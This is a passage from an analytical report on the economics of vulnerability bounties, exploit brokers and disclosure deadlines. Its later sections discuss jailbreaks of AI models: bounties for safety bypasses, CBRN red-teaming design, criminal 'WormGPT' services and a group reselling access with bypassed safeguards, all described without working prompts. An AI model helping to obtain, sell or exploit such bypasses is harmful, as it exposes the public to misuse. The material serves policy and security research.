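The evidence that higher rewards caused the increase is weaker than the monthly averages suggest. For all bugs together, the regression discontinuity design estimated a jump of 10 bugs a month, with an interval from 8 fewer to 28 more. For Tier 0, the jump was 2.3 bugs a month and statistically significant, but it can be attributed to the reward only if nothing else relevant changed at the same time. In October 2024, Google launched a separate bounty programme for its cloud products, with its own publicity. When the team excluded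 all cloud bugs, the rise in the total disappeared, but the rises in Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports remained. Google also changed its public categories when it raised the rewards, and the old table had no "Tier 0", so some of the Tier 0 jump could come from how staff sorted the bugs.

The effect may also fade. In 2025 the total kept growing, but it also grew in the comparison programmes, as AI tools spread and Google added AI products to one of them. Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports tapered off later that year, possibly because researchers had already found the easier ones. If so, higher rewards may produce a burst of discoveries at first and fewer later.

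### Why earlier studies found weaker effects

Older research gave less reason to think that pay mattered much. Sridhar and Ng (2021) used data from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations, and found that researchers responded only weakly to pay. Finifter and colleagues (2013) studied the Chrome and Firefox programmes and suggested that bounties find flaws more cheaply than full-time staff do. That is a reason to run a bounty, but it isn't evidence about the effect of paying more.

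*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne and found that researchers tend to move to new ones. Most programmes received a burst of reports within weeks of launch, after which the rate declined. To explain this, the team multiplied a researcher's chance of finding *k* bugs in one programme by the total reward for finding them. The reward grew roughly as *k*^1.40, but the chance shrank as *k*^−1.85, so the expected payoff fell as *k*^−0.45, or by about 27% with each doubling of *k*. For a researcher who moved among programmes, the expected payoff grew slightly, as *k*^0.19.

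A researcher therefore does better by taking the finds that suit their skills and then moving on to another programme. In the team's simplest regression, each new programme that opened in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. Higher bounties at the new programmes seemed to draw a few more reports away, but the evidence for this was weak.

The Google study's results are mostly consistent with this research. Its overall elasticity of 0.21 is also low, and counting all bugs together will hide a large change in which bugs people look for. Comparing programmes is also difficult because they differ in much besides price. For instance, a company may pay well because its software is hard to break, and would then receive few reports despite its high rewards.

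Google was also nearly alone in raising its rewards in the second half of 2024. That made its hard targets more attractive to professionals compared with other companies' targets, much as launching a new program does in Maillart and colleagues' data. OpenAI, Apple and others have since raised their rewards. If all the large companies paid more at once, each would probably gain less than Google did, because they would be bidding for many of the same people.

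### Who bears the cost of checking

A company that runs a bug bounty has to spend time reading every report, whether or not it describes a real flaw. From January 2013 to June 2015, 34.5% of the submissions to Bugcrowd's public programmes were invalid. At HackerOne the figure was 54% before the platform took action in 2015. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) gives both figures and uses a simple model to explain why bug hunters send so many invalid reports.

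A hacker in the model spends *t* hours looking for flaws and *v* hours checking the results. The search turns up *D*(*t*) possible flaws, of which a share *Φ* are real. If each real one earns a bounty *b*, and an hour of the hacker's time is worth *W*, the hacker's net gain is

*b* × *Φ* × *D*(*t*) − *W* × (*t* + *v*).

In this formula, checking only reduces the hacker's profit. It doesn't make more of the discoveries real, and a real flaw earns the same bounty whether or not the hacker checked it. The most profitable choice is therefore to set *v* to zero, send everything, and leave the company to work out which flaws are real. Real hackers have reputations to protect, but the basic incentive is a clear case of the multitask problem, because the bounty pays for discovery and not for checking.

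Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies for invalid reports. A company can accept reports only from people with a good record of valid ones, limit how many reports each person may send, or deduct money for each invalid report. They simulated a programme in which one discovery in five was real and a valid report was worth ten times the cost of processing it. When all hackers were equally good at checking their discoveries, the accuracy requirement improved the company's net benefit by up to 70%, the deduction by 69% and the limit on reports by 55%. When they added a second group who were worse at checking, the gains were 31% for the accuracy requirement, 52% for the deduction and 13% for the limit.

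The deduction did best in the mixed group because each hacker could decide how much checking was worthwhile. Suppose a valid report earns $500 and an invalid one costs its sender $20. Sending an unchecked report is then profitable on average only if its chance of being valid exceeds 20 ÷ 520, or about 4%. With a $100 deduction, the chance has to exceed about 17%. Hackers who can easily raise that chance by checking will do so, and the others will withhold their weakest reports.

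These percentages depend on the numbers Laszka and colleagues put into their model, so the ranking is more useful than the exact gains. HackerOne provides some real-world evidence for the first two remedies. It let companies demand a minimum record and cap each person's submissions, and by its own account the share of invalid reports fell to about 25%. But all three remedies can put off people who would have sent valuable reports, particularly if the bounty is low. A limit on reports is the easiest to get wrong, and in the simulation a badly chosen one left the company worse off than having no policy.

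### AI-written reports and closed programmes

AI tools have made unchecked reports much easier to produce. Suppose a tool cuts the time needed to search the small website from ten hours to one, but so many people use it that the chance of being first falls from 40% to 10%. The expected pay still rises from $10 an hour to $25, which is slightly more than the hard target pays even at Google's new price. Such a tool can therefore undo some of the steering that a company achieved by raising its top reward, and the company still has to read every report.

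Wang and colleagues note that by 2025, AI-written "slop" had greatly increased the load on the people who review reports, sometimes to a critical degree. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a free tool for transferring data, complained about it that year in a post called *Death by a thousand slops*. In January 2026 the project ended its cash bounty to remove the incentive for sending junk, but it continued to accept reports.

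In July GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bug bounty into a public and a private programme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google had warned in March about reports of nonexistent or trivial bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In October Google paused its open-source programme, which had paid from $100 to $31,337 and was one of the two programmes that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison.

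Google didn't close the bounty completely. Poireault reports that Google still accepts findings about the supply chain, the process by which code reaches its users, and will deal with reports it already has. It has pointed researchers to its other bounties and its Patch Rewards Program, and expects to give an update on a new format in early 2027. Paying for patches may help with the flood of reports, because the sender does some of the work that Google's engineers would otherwise do.

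Ending payment removes the financial incentive to submit junk, but it also removes a professional's reason to look for flaws. A private, invitation-only scheme keeps the reward and works much like Laszka and colleagues' accuracy requirement. However, talented newcomers have no record, and such newcomers supplied part of Google's gain in 2024, so a private scheme needs a way for outsiders to earn an invitation. Rejecting every report written with AI would be a poor way to screen out junk, since AI tools now find many real flaws.

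### OpenAI's bonuses for quality, loyalty and new features

OpenAI has responded by paying more and attaching conditions to the extra money. Its security bounty, which covers software flaws but not jailbreaks, paid at most $20,000 when it opened in 2023. OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 it announced a new schedule that kept the same top base reward and mainly raised the lower ones. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, or up to $100,000 if they are exceptional, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

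The first bonus multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report. OpenAI wants a reliable proof of concept that isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could exploit it and demonstrates the impact. The bonus pays researchers for work that the hacker in Laszka and colleagues' model would skip, but it gives them no reason to hold back a bad report, which earns nothing with or without the multiplier. A bonus based on the share of a researcher's reports that are valid would do more to discourage bad ones.

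The second is a loyalty scheme with five tiers, in which higher tiers earn larger bonuses. It gives researchers a reason to stay when a new programme opens elsewhere. Maillart and colleagues would probably have advised against it. They found that each person makes only a limited number of discoveries in a given programme, and recommended spending money on recruiting new people instead of keeping those who have already done well. At Google, however, veterans found many of the additional high-value bugs. Keeping experienced researchers may be more useful to a company whose products change constantly, because they always have new code to examine.

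OpenAI will also run short campaigns with separate pools of money for people who test newly launched features. This resembles another suggestion from Maillart and colleagues, to direct attention to major updates and raise rewards temporarily while the new code is likely to contain more bugs.

The company made the increase partly retroactive. Reports still awaiting a reward get the new rates, and researchers who received one in the previous 30 days get the difference. A researcher who expects rewards to rise has a reason to delay reporting a finding, and back payment removes much of the advantage of waiting. An earlier proposal by the computer scientist Andy Ozment would have raised the reward for each flaw steadily until somebody reported it. That would also give researchers a reason to wait. Fear that a rival will report first limits the delay, but it is weakest for the rare flaws that few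 others could find.

OpenAI's reward schedule is only a month old, so there are no results yet. The company is also searching its own systems more intensively. In November it announced another internal security sprint, in which its staff and researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, will use its models to test its defences. The more flaws these sprints find, the less likely outsiders are to find one first. Part of the increase in rewards may only compensate outsiders for those lower odds.

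### When experts are few and checking is dangerous

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it told researchers to report model safety problems through a separate form, saying these were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In March 2026 the company opened a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). For the three years in between, its general public bounty paid people to look for ways to break into ChatGPT but not for ways to misuse it. Holmström and Milgrom's theory suggests that this would have drawn professionals towards security flaws, even if misuse mattered more.

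The Google study suggests that a high reward can steer skilled people towards a particular kind of target, so the choice of what earns the top reward is especially important for catastrophic risks. If a company pays most for the most dangerous answer a model can give, it encourages its best testers to produce the text that would do the most damage if leaked. It could instead pay according to how reliably a method defeats the safeguards and how many kinds of request it works on. This would reward the information engineers need to fix the safeguards, without paying more for more complete weapon instructions.

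A higher reward is less likely to increase the number of qualified people. Google's bounties paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023, and even there, raising rewards in 2024 did not attract more newcomers than usual. Far fewer people both know enough about dangerous pathogens to judge a model's answers and are free to test it. If several AI companies raise their prizes at once, they may mainly move these people from one model to another. Higher prizes could still attract good jailbreakers with no training in biology, who can defeat a safeguard but may not know whether the answer they get is dangerous or nonsense.

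Using only a few experts can miss problems, because different people find different things. Laszka and colleagues describe an experiment in which 30 people reviewed a small web application containing seven flaws. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95% of the time. However, each additional person who learns of a dangerous finding could leak it. AI companies could compromise by sharing a pool of vetted testers and rotating them between models. Each model would get new testers, as Maillart and colleagues recommend for software, without enlarging the group of people who handle dangerous material.

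Checking whether a finding is real and serious causes the most trouble. For a software flaw, a company wants the finder to prove as much as possible before sending the report, and OpenAI's quality bonus pays for a demonstration of impact. For a biological weapon, the equivalent proof would be showing that the model's instructions work, which nobody should do. Even asking an outsider to refine the model's answer until an expert finds it convincing would create a more dangerous document. A quality bonus for such findings should therefore pay only for evidence that the safeguard fails repeatedly. A small group with managed access can then judge how dangerous the answer is.

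That group's time is expensive, and a company can't safely pass its work to an ordinary triage contractor. In Laszka and colleagues' simulation, a valid report was worth 10 units to the company, the most profitable bounty was about 2, and processing any report cost 1. At those values, reading an unchecked report is worthwhile if it has at least a 13% chance of being valid. If processing cost 4 units, the chance would have to be about 50%. A high processing cost therefore favours inviting people with a proven record over paying anyone who sends a report, even though it excludes some talented strangers. Deducting money for mistakes would be risky here, because it might drive away experts the company can't replace.

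For some experts, a prize is a bad offer. A virologist who can earn $150 an hour as a consultant might have a 10% chance of finding a serious jailbreak in 40 hours, and a 50% chance of being first if they find one. A $25,000 prize would then be worth about $31 an hour on average, and the company would have to offer $120,000 to match the consulting work. Or it could pay the virologist a flat $6,000 for the week. The expected cost is the same as for the $120,000 prize, but the virologist no longer bears the risk and has no financial reason to exaggerate a weak result or hide a null one. But a flat fee doesn't guarantee careful work, so the company would have to choose people it trusts or keep records of what they tested.

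## Exploit brokers and others who pay for secrecy

Unlike a bug bounty, which pays a researcher to help remove a flaw, an exploit broker pays for a flaw that stays in place. A working attack is worth little to a spy agency once the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

### How a sale works

*The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) gives one of the few first-hand accounts of such a sale. Miller, who had worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) for five years, found a flaw in a common Linux program in 2005. After a long dispute between Miller and the NSA over whether the discovery was classified, a friend offered it to several parts of the US government for a 10% commission. One offered $10,000. Another agreed to $80,000 so quickly that Miller suspected he had asked for too little. That offer required the attack to work on a particular version of Linux, which it didn't yet.

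Miller handed over the exploit so that the buyer could test it. Two weeks later the buyer still hadn't decided, and Miller had no way to take the information back. He posted a hash of the exploit, a digital fingerprint that could later prove he had known of it, on a public mailing list. Then he settled for $50,000 with no conditions, and a cheque came a little over a week later.

The seller's first offer has to be vague, because a buyer who learns which program has the flaw, and roughly what kind of flaw it is, may find it without paying. Proving that the exploit works is even harder, because a buyer won't pay for an attack it hasn't seen working, but may no longer need the seller once it has the exploit. Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian firm that sold surveillance software to governments, show how buyers and sellers dealt with this. Tsyrklevich (2015) reports in *Hacking Team*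 that the firm had three days to test its first exploit from Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, before paying. In talks with one broker, it negotiated a two-week test period.

The two sides also agree on whether the sale is exclusive. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale, while one broker asked $105,000 for an exclusive Firefox exploit and $84,000 for a shared one. Exclusivity is hard to enforce because sellers still know what they sold and are, in Miller's words, "merely agreeing not to share it".

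Paying in instalments gives them a reason to keep that promise. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) gives the typical terms as 50% up front, 25% after 30 days if nobody has discovered the flaw, and the last 25% after another 30 days. Toropov's first two sales to Hacking Team roughly followed this pattern. When a patch closed the flaw behind the third exploit within a month, he supplied a replacement for free.

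A researcher who sells an exploit for $100,000 on these terms and then tells the vendor loses $50,000 if the vendor patches the flaw within the month. Someone else's discovery could cost the researcher just as much, but at RAND's 90-day rediscovery rate of 0.87%, the expected loss would be at most $435. At that rate, the instalments mostly pay the researcher to stay silent for two months. The risk is higher for some targets. Miller was helping an acquaintance sell a PowerPoint flaw for $12,000 when Microsoft patched it, 24 days after its discovery, and the sale collapsed.

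Some AI companies' bounties also require secrecy, but the companies' engineers can work on a repair in the meantime. A broker doesn't tell the vendor, so the flaw can stay secret indefinitely. Toropov sold Hacking Team a flaw in Adobe's Flash in January 2014, and it stayed secret until the firm's emails leaked in July 2015.

### What governments buy and keep

Much of the lawful demand comes from governments. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) compiles about 150 prices from court papers, leaks and press reports. The list includes $25.1 million that the NSA budgeted for buying flaws in 2013 and $900,000 that the FBI paid in 2016 for a way into the iPhone of one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California.

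A government that buys a flaw has to decide whether to tell the vendor. Keeping the flaw secret preserves a tool for spying or police work but leaves the public exposed to anyone else who finds it. In its first report on the subject, the US government said it disclosed 39 such flaws in 2023, according to Zero Day, the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter. The number it kept isn't public. A purchase contract can also prevent the government from making this decision. The FBI said in 2016 that it couldn't submit the iPhone method for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

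The low rediscovery rates RAND found make keeping a flaw secret look fairly safe, but they don't measure how often a rival government secretly holds the same one. Secret tools also spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a single iPhone attack that several surveillance companies and suspected state-backed groups have used in separate campaigns since at least November 2025.

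### Published prices and real ones

Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, publishes the prices it pays for exploits. *Edge Under Siege*, a TrendAI report, compares them with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into fully updated devices and the organisers report the flaws to the vendors. Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million for an attack that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner. TrendAI puts that at roughly 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a phone. Crowdfense offers $50,000 for an attack on a home router, or two to five times the contest prize. TrendAI runs the contest, so it has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check the prices.

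A broker's advertised prices may be far from what it pays. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* estimates that real prices are 30% to 70% of the advertised maximum. But in 2023 Sergey Zelenyuk, who runs the Russian broker Operation Zero, suggested that rivals were probably offering more than their outdated lists showed, according to SecurityWeek. Operation Zero was then advertising up to $20 million for phone exploits, so he had a reason to make high prices sound normal.

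The compilation contrasts that $20 million with the average of about $162,000 that Operation Zero paid for each of eight stolen exploits. This average is probably too low because it counts only the $1.3 million in upfront payments that appears in court papers. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* reports that the contracts promised more than $4 million, or over $500,000 per exploit. One contract was for $2 million, which matched a reward the broker had advertised.

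AI is now changing the supply of exploits. In October 2026 the security firm XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a complete attack on Chrome in six days, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) valued it at $250,000. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed each month has doubled this year. Easier discovery should push prices down, but it also helps defenders find the same flaws, so a government may need to replace its exploits more often. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) describes the market's future as one of the most hotly debated topics.

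Advertised prices for the most valuable exploits have stayed high. Crowdfense was still offering up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2026, according to ForkLog. Buyers in China are harder to observe because most of the programmes that openly bought flaws there have disappeared from public view since the rules changed.

### The researcher's choice

A researcher who could sell to either side has to weigh more than the two prices. Let *B* be the bounty, *b* the chance that the vendor pays it, and *C* the value of public credit. Let *P* be the broker's list price and *s* the share of it that the researcher expects to collect. Finally, let *L* be the expected cost of legal trouble, and *M* the sum the researcher would give up to avoid arming a stranger. Reporting the flaw is the better choice when

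*bB* + *C* > *sP* − *L* − *M*.

Apple's top bounty for an iPhone flaw is $2 million, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, and if there is a 90% chance that Apple pays, the offer is worth $1.8 million. Crowdfense's top price is $7 million. If it agrees to pay half of that in the usual instalments, and the flaw has a 10% chance of coming to light each month, the researcher can expect about 93% of the agreed price, or $3.25 million. To prefer Apple's offer, the researcher would have to value credit, legal safety and a clear conscience at about $1.45 million in total.

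The table shows this gap for three targets, under the same assumptions, if the broker pays 30%, 50% or 70% of its list price. The Chrome figure is the value of XBOW's attack, and the router figure is the top Pwn2Own prize.

| Target | Defensive payment | Crowdfense's list price | Gap at 30% | Gap at 50% | Gap at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $2 million | $7 million | $150,000 | $1.45 million | $2.74 million |
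| Chrome on a desktop | $250,000 | $1.5 million | $192,000 | $471,000 | $749,000 |
| Home router | $25,000 | $50,000 | −$8,600 | $700 | $10,000 |

For a router exploit, the contest can already pay more than a broker. The gaps for phones and browsers are large, but they depend heavily on how much of the list price a broker actually pays, which is the least certain number in the calculation. The gaps may also be overstated. *What Is a Bug Worth?* argues that a broker buys a working attack while a bounty buys only a defect, in which case part of the broker's price pays for the extra labour.

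The legal risk of selling to a broker varies widely. Selling to one that serves the researcher's own government may carry almost no risk, while US sanctions have barred Americans from dealing with Operation Zero since February 2026. Some researchers can also choose a broker over the vendor in good conscience, because they are glad to help their country's intelligence services. But they may not know whom they are helping. Netragard, an American broker, claimed to sell only to buyers in the United States, yet it knowingly supplied Hacking Team through an American intermediary after researchers had reported that governments were using Hacking Team's software against activists.

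### Whether bounties have to match brokers

The argument for matching brokers' prices depends on there being skilled people who could sell to either side. Toropov had reported dozens of flaws to two defensive programmes since 2011. Those reports dropped sharply in late 2013, around the time of the first sale to Hacking Team, and Tsyrklevich thinks the drop might mark the start of Toropov's secret sales. Google's higher rewards in 2024 also brought in more of the most valuable bugs, which suggests that such people do respond to money. Even so, a vendor can pay less than a broker if credit for the find, safety and a clear conscience make up the difference for the seller.

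Most bug hunters never get an offer from a broker. Miller reports that one broker, SnoSoft, received about five submissions a day and closed one or two high-quality deals a month, or roughly 1% of submissions. Raising every bounty to a broker's price would mostly pay more to people who would have reported the flaws they found anyway.

Vendors would also be bidding against governments. Cluley's *Google and Microsoft can't outbid the US govt* reports that in 2012 the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian argued that vendors would always lose to the NSA. ForkLog puts Google's total bounty payments for 2025 at about $17 million, enough to buy two iPhone exploits at Crowdfense's top price. Vendors also have to buy more flaws than a spy agency does, because the agency needs only one that works, while a vendor that wants a safe product has to keep buying until few are left.

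Very high bounties could also corrupt a vendor's own staff. An engineer who knows of an unfixed flaw could pass it to a friend outside the company and split the reward. Katie Moussouris, who launched Microsoft's first bounties, has long warned about such perverse incentives and argued that defenders shouldn't try to outbid the attackers' market. She points out that if bounties pay far better than jobs preventing or fixing flaws, skilled people have less reason to take those jobs.

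These objections are strong for phones and browsers, where matching a broker could cost millions of dollars per flaw. They are much weaker for home routers, where about $11,000 more would match a broker that pays 70% of its list price. TrendAI argues that state-backed attackers favour routers and firewalls because exploits for them are cheap for the access they give. If that's right, defenders should start outbidding brokers for those exploits.

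### The executive who sold to Operation Zero

Brokers can also buy from people whose job is to guard exploits. Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before joining Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies and is owned by the defence contractor L3Harris. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero under the name "John Taylor".

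The contracts in the court papers look much like Hacking Team's. The first was worth about $240,000. The last provided for $300,000 followed by two payments of $100,000, and another included at least three months of technical support at $10,000 a month. Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same period, although his lawyer and family told the court that he had been depressed and had money troubles. The lawyer also argued that Williams had sold only the tools he thought least likely to do harm, which would mean that his conscience limited what he sold without stopping him from selling.

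Williams had evidence that he had lost control of the tools. He discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, yet he sold at least one more tool. In October 2024 Trenchant learned that some of its tools had leaked, and it had Williams oversee the internal investigation. The company fired one of his subordinates, who denies stealing anything. Williams knew that the FBI was investigating when he signed his last contract in June 2025.

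Williams pleaded guilty that October. On February 24, 2026, a US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Zero Day reports that his restitution payments later came to $11.3 million. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, Williams's own estimate of the value of two of the tools.

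The US Treasury and State Department announced sanctions on the same day against Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and several associates. The Hacker News (2026) reports that those sanctioned included a second broker, Advance Security Solutions, which offers bounties for exploits of American software. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this was the State Department's first use of a law on the theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions freeze the targets' property within US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to deal with them. The sanctions do less to deter a researcher in a country that doesn't enforce them.

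A larger bounty wouldn't have tempted Williams away from the broker, because he couldn't openly claim one for tools that belonged to his employer. The case is more useful as a warning about storing dangerous findings. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams, a trusted insider, carried it out on a portable drive. An AI company that collects working jailbreaks, or a contest that collects catastrophe scenarios, creates a similar store. Whoever runs the store should record who opens each file and have outsiders investigate any leak, since the person in charge may have stolen the files.

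### Criminal sales and the market for jailbreaks

Criminals also trade in zero-days, flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about, but much of the evidence comes from advertisements. The Russian security firm BI.ZONE analysed such adverts and found that 77% of the flaws on sale were never publicly described, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). Attackers may be using many flaws that vendors never learn about, but some sellers may also be advertising flaws that don't exist, which would never be publicly described either.

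Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records an example of the problem, an April advert for an attack that supposedly gave deep access to a current iPhone. The seller wanted $17,000 for exclusive rights, or $900 to $3,000 for a shared copy. Crowdfense offers millions for the best iPhone attacks, so anyone who really had one would be foolish to sell it for $17,000.

There is no sign of a market for jailbreaks like the one that brokers run for exploits. Crowdfense's list covers phones, browsers, routers and business software, but not ways past an AI model's safeguards. The US Treasury says that Operation Zero has sought methods to extract personal data that people upload to AI applications, but these would be a way to spy on a model's users rather than to get dangerous help from the model.

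Criminals sell access to models without working safeguards, usually as a service. The security firm KELA reported that discussion of jailbreaks on criminal forums rose by 52% in 2024, but this measures interest, not sales. Another security firm, Cato Networks, reported in 2025 that two services marketed as "WormGPT" ran on existing models, Grok and Mixtral, so their customers were mostly paying for somebody else's model with a jailbreak added. Microsoft has stronger evidence of resale. In 2025 it took legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139, which it accused of using stolen customer credentials to access AI services, bypassing the safeguards and selling access to others. Some of the buyers made sexual images of celebrities. None of these cases involved a jailbreak for CBRN weapons.

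Jailbreaks suit a broker's contract poorly. An exploit runs on the victim's device, where the vendor may never see it, but a jailbreak of a hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so every use risks exposing it. Anthropic needed only about two weeks to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, less time than a seller normally waits for the second instalment. A promise of exclusivity is also worth little, because a buyer may be able to forward a jailbreak as plain text to someone with no technical skill. A criminal who wants help with fraud can often use an open-weight model instead, which limits what anyone will pay for a jailbreak of a commercial one.

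These reasons explain why jailbreaks for everyday crime are cheap, but they are less reassuring about mass harm. A spy agency wants an attack that works for years, while someone planning a biological attack might need a jailbreak for only one afternoon. Such a buyer would care little if the jailbreak was soon fixed or couldn't be resold, and could pay for it privately without any advert. The lack of known sales is therefore only weak evidence that none happen.

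Most people who find jailbreaks would presumably refuse such a buyer at any price, and selling to one would carry far more legal risk than selling a browser exploit. Their usual alternative to a bounty is to post the jailbreak online for free. An AI company can compete with that while paying far less than a broker would, as long as it offers a clear way to report jailbreaks and some credit for reporting them.

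## Disclosure deadlines and the speed of fixes

A researcher who reports a flaw to the vendor instead of selling it still has to decide how long to keep quiet. While the flaw is secret, the vendor has little reason to hurry, because most of the harm from an attack falls on its users. Setting a publication date gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw sooner. But if the date passes without a fix, attackers learn of the flaw while users are still unprotected.

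### Why vendors patch late

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model of this trade-off. A social planner, such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period of *T* days during which the flaw stays secret. The vendor then chooses the day *t* on which to release a patch. Patching quickly is expensive because engineers have to drop other work, so the cost *c*(*t*) falls as *t* rises. Users' expected losses, *L*(*t*, *T*), rise with *t*.

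The vendor bears only a share *λ* of those losses, for example through lost sales. In simple form, it chooses *t* to minimise

*c*(*t*) + *λL*(*t*, *T*),

while the planner wants to minimise the cost to everyone,

*c*(*t*) + *L*(*t*, *T*).

Because *λ* is normally less than 1, the vendor patches later than is best for society. The planner can push the vendor to patch sooner by shortening the protected period.

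Suppose a patch on day *t* costs the vendor $3.6 million ÷ *t*, so a patch on day 60 costs $60,000 and one on day 120 costs $30,000. While the flaw is secret, users lose an average of $1,000 a day, since an attacker may find it independently. Once it is public, they lose $10,000 a day until the patch arrives. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that users install the patch at once.)

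| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of patching | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | Day 38 | $95,000 | $109,000 | $204,000 |
| Immediate publication | Day 38 | $95,000 | $379,000 | $474,000 |

The best day to patch is day 60, when another day's delay would save $1,000 in patching costs and cost users $1,000. The vendor bears only $250 of that daily loss, so without a deadline it waits until day 120. With a 60-day deadline, it patches on time because each day of lateness would cost it $2,500. With a 30-day deadline, it doesn't patch until day 38, because on day 30 another day's delay still saves it $4,000, more than the $2,500 that lateness costs. Users are then exposed to a publicly known flaw for eight days, and the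 total cost is higher than with no deadline.

Immediate publication is best only if it doesn't add to users' losses. This can be the case when attackers are already using the flaw, or when users can protect themselves by switching off the faulty feature. Arora and colleagues found that such workarounds justify a shorter protected period, although publishing sooner can hurt users who can't apply them.

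A finite deadline is best when publication would help attackers but the threat of it speeds up the fix. If a fix will take three years whatever anyone does, publishing the details before then only adds to the harm. If no fix will ever come, then under the model there is no reason to publish them at all.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents a different model, which supports disclosure under a narrower condition. The vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. If searching is hard, attackers are unlikely to find the flaw unless an update points them to it. AI tools make searching easier, so they strengthen the case for disclosure in this model.

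### How vendors and attackers respond to publication

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) tested whether disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, it estimated that the chance of a patch appearing on a given day rose to nearly two and a half times its previous level once the flaw was public. If a vendor had a constant 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, for example, disclosure would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

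This is good evidence that vendors respond to publicity, but the flaws that became public early may have differed from the others in ways the team couldn't measure. It also doesn't directly test deadlines, which are meant to prompt fixes before flaws become public.

Attackers also respond to disclosure. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş searched download records from 11 million computers for files known to exploit particular flaws, and checked whether any had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

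The damage probably rose by much less. Someone with a secret exploit tends to save it for a few valuable targets, while many later attacks are crude and fail against patched computers. The 312 days also show a danger of secrecy, since some users were under attack for most of a year without knowing it.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared publishing everything at once with telling the vendor first. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the potential targets, but it didn't change the total number of attacks. Timing therefore matters most when the fix isn't ready. The effect was stronger when many flaws were appearing, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all. This is worrying now that AI tools have greatly increased the number of flaws disclosed each month.

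Even a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks spiked after a previously unknown flaw was patched, then gradually declined. This is why many disclosure policies, like Chrome's, set a second waiting period between the patch and the release of technical details.

### Project Zero's record

The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find serious flaws in its own and other companies' software. Vendors get 90 days to produce a patch. If they meet the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details. It can allow 14 extra days when a patch is nearly ready, but gives vendors only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

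Project Zero reported 376 flaws under the 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. When Ryan Schoen reviewed the record in *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), vendors had fixed 351 (93%) and declined to fix 14, and 11 were still open. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. From 2019 to 2021, Linux developers took an average of 25 days and Microsoft took 83.

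Microsoft's average was just inside the limit, as the model predicts for a vendor that would otherwise take longer. But there was no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, and vendors had other reasons to get faster. A report from a famous team at Google may also get more attention than one from a stranger, so a lone researcher who copies the 90-day rule may not get the same results.

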